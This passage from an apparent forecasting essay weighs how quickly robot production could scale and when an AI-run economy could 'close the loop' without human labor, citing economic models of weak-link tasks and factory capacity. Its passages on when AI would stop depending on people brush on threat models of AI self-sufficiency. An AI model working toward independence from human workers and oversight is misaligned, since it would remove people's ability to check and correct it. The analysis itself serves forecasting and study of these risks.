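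Whether car plants could make a billion robots a year depends on whether one compares robots and cars by weight or by floor space. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so the plants would have to make about 11 robots for each vehicle. By weight this is easy, because a 1.5-ton car weighs as much as 20 robots of 75 kilograms. By floor space it's much harder. Epoch estimates that a robot plant makes about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, compared with 0.1 vehicles for a car plant. At that rate, all the world's car plants would make about 80 million robots a year, a twelfth of Todd's figure. Epoch's estimate is based partly on one company's target for a plant that has barely started production, and a mature plant could fit its lines closer together. Even then, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion reducers of the first kind, 2,000 times present output.

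A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the post *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed that factories would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Todd replied that they roughly agreed about a world with only human managers. He thought early profit margins of 90–99% would give companies a huge incentive, though incentives and coordination were probably stronger in World War II. His estimate is useful for the stage before superintelligence, and it differs from the commenter's, again, because of how much faster AI could manage the work. Forethought cites Todd for how quickly robots could scale up and expects the returns from AI-directed labor to come sooner.

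### One task in twenty

Mass-producing robots doesn't complete a closed loop, because people may still do a few jobs that machines can't. Binder argues that these jobs would do little to slow growth. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes about 4.3 years, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

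Economists who study automation usually expect leftover tasks to matter much more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential:

*Y* = (∫ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) d*i*)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*Y* is total output and *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. When *σ* is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of most tasks is infinite, because the remaining tasks limit it. Jones and Tonetti call these remaining tasks *weak links* and set *σ* at 0.3.

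The January 2026 draft, marked "very preliminary", found that automation would leave output only 4% higher in 2040 than steady growth would, and 19% higher in 2060. Jones and Tonetti lowered the 2060 figure to 13% in a March draft. Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), appear to put it at 15%. These estimates all assume that AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the March draft would pass 6% a year by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Unless people always had to do some of the tasks, income would then become infinite before 2060, which means that the model breaks down.

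Binder's 20-fold limit makes leftover tasks more of an obstacle than the economists do, although Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider divide largely to weak links. To compare the two using Jones and Tonetti's formula, suppose that all tasks matter equally, people do all of them at first, and machines then become infinitely good at 95% of them. If people did the remaining 5% at the same rate as before, output would be multiplied by 20^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)), or 3.6. If all the freed workers moved to those tasks, output there would rise 20-fold, and total output would rise 72-fold. Binder's limit corresponds to a *σ* of zero.

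The gap lengths differ because the human share of tasks shrinks at different speeds. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when the split of income between capital and labor is steady, income per person grows each year by roughly 0.5% plus 1.43 times the rate at which human tasks disappear. That rate starts at 1.7% a year in their projection from past patterns and at 4% in the one modeled on the computer industry. At those rates, the set of human tasks halves in 41 years and 17 years, respectively. For output to double every year while people remained essential, the set would have to halve about every 17 months.

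Binder starts after most of that has happened. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) likewise argues that the elasticity hardly matters once people are no longer the weak links, so the dispute is about when robots can do general labor as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and reads Jones's slow case as implying the 2040s or later. The post also predicts weak links after 2030, but ones like energy supply, which more machines can relieve. This is a fair description of the dispute, but it doesn't settle when such robots will arrive.

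Which tasks are left to humans also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that humans will likely keep doing for decades include calming a patient with dementia through the night, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. AI could manage without the first three. Rewiring is similar to the electrical work in data centers and power stations, so it is one of the tasks that could delay a closed loop.

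Lee's last 1% is a different kind of obstacle. He didn't say how long it would last when he raised it, but he expects people and robots to complement each other "for a long time", and his fifty-year median implies decades. By Binder's arithmetic, a leftover 1% should be even less of a problem than 5%, because it allows 100-fold growth. But that arithmetic assumes workers can be wherever the leftover work is, which Lee disputes with his example of the mine in Chile.

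Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a mine employs 100 people and robots take over 99% of the work. The remaining work would fill one job, but if something can go wrong at any hour, the mine needs about five people to cover every shift. The same workforce can then staff 20 times as many mines, not 100 times as many. A quarry with 20 workers would also need five people to cover every shift, so its workforce could staff only four times as many quarries, and growth would run into a shortage of workers after two doublings. Small, scattered sites therefore limit growth much sooner than the share of work left to people would suggest.

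Even if Binder is right about growth, AI would still depend on people for those 4.3 years, however many robots it had. Jones adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. An attacker could wreck the human economy by breaking one link, but a self-sufficient AI would have to keep all of them running.

### When waits add up

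The total wait depends on whether each stage needs the one before it. If AI-directed labor has to produce recordings that train the robots, and those robots have to build the fabs, the times add up. If companies expand reducer plants while they build assembly plants, only the longer job counts. For example, when an assembly plant takes nine months and the reducer expansion takes two years, the wait is two years if they overlap and two years and nine months if one follows the other. In Epoch's estimate the two overlap, which is partly why large-scale production fits within three years.

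Even if work on the four links overlaps, the loop closes only when the last one can run without people. Suppose each link has a 50% chance of reaching that point within two years. If the chances are independent, there is only about a 6% chance that all four will, so the typical wait for a closed loop is much longer than for any one link. If general-purpose robots solve all four at once, as Cotra expects, the chance stays close to 50%. A forecaster who gives every link a two-year median could therefore expect the loop to close in two years or in several, depending on how far the links share a solution.

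*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, 2023) lists ten conditions, estimates the probability of each given that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the results. It gives 60% for cheap, capable robots and 46% for a massive expansion of chips and power, which multiply to 28%. This method makes each requirement explicit, but it estimates whether all of them will be met by a deadline, not which will be met first. Each estimate also has to account for the earlier conditions being met. If cheap robots could do any physical job, expanding chips and power would be much easier, and an estimate that ignored this would be too low.

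Robots can also come before AI can do all cognitive work, as they do in Plan A. Sevilla thinks the length of the robot stage depends on whether investors see it coming and start building early. The stage would also be shorter if AI took longer to master cognitive work, because robot production would have more time to grow first. If humanoid output doubled every year from 2025, it would be about 130,000 a year in 2028 and 16 million in 2035. If AI mastered cognitive work in 2028, output would still need more than six doublings to reach the rate in *AI 2027*. If AI did so in 2035, output would already be above that rate. A forecaster who delays superintelligence by several years therefore shouldn't delay every later event by the same amount.
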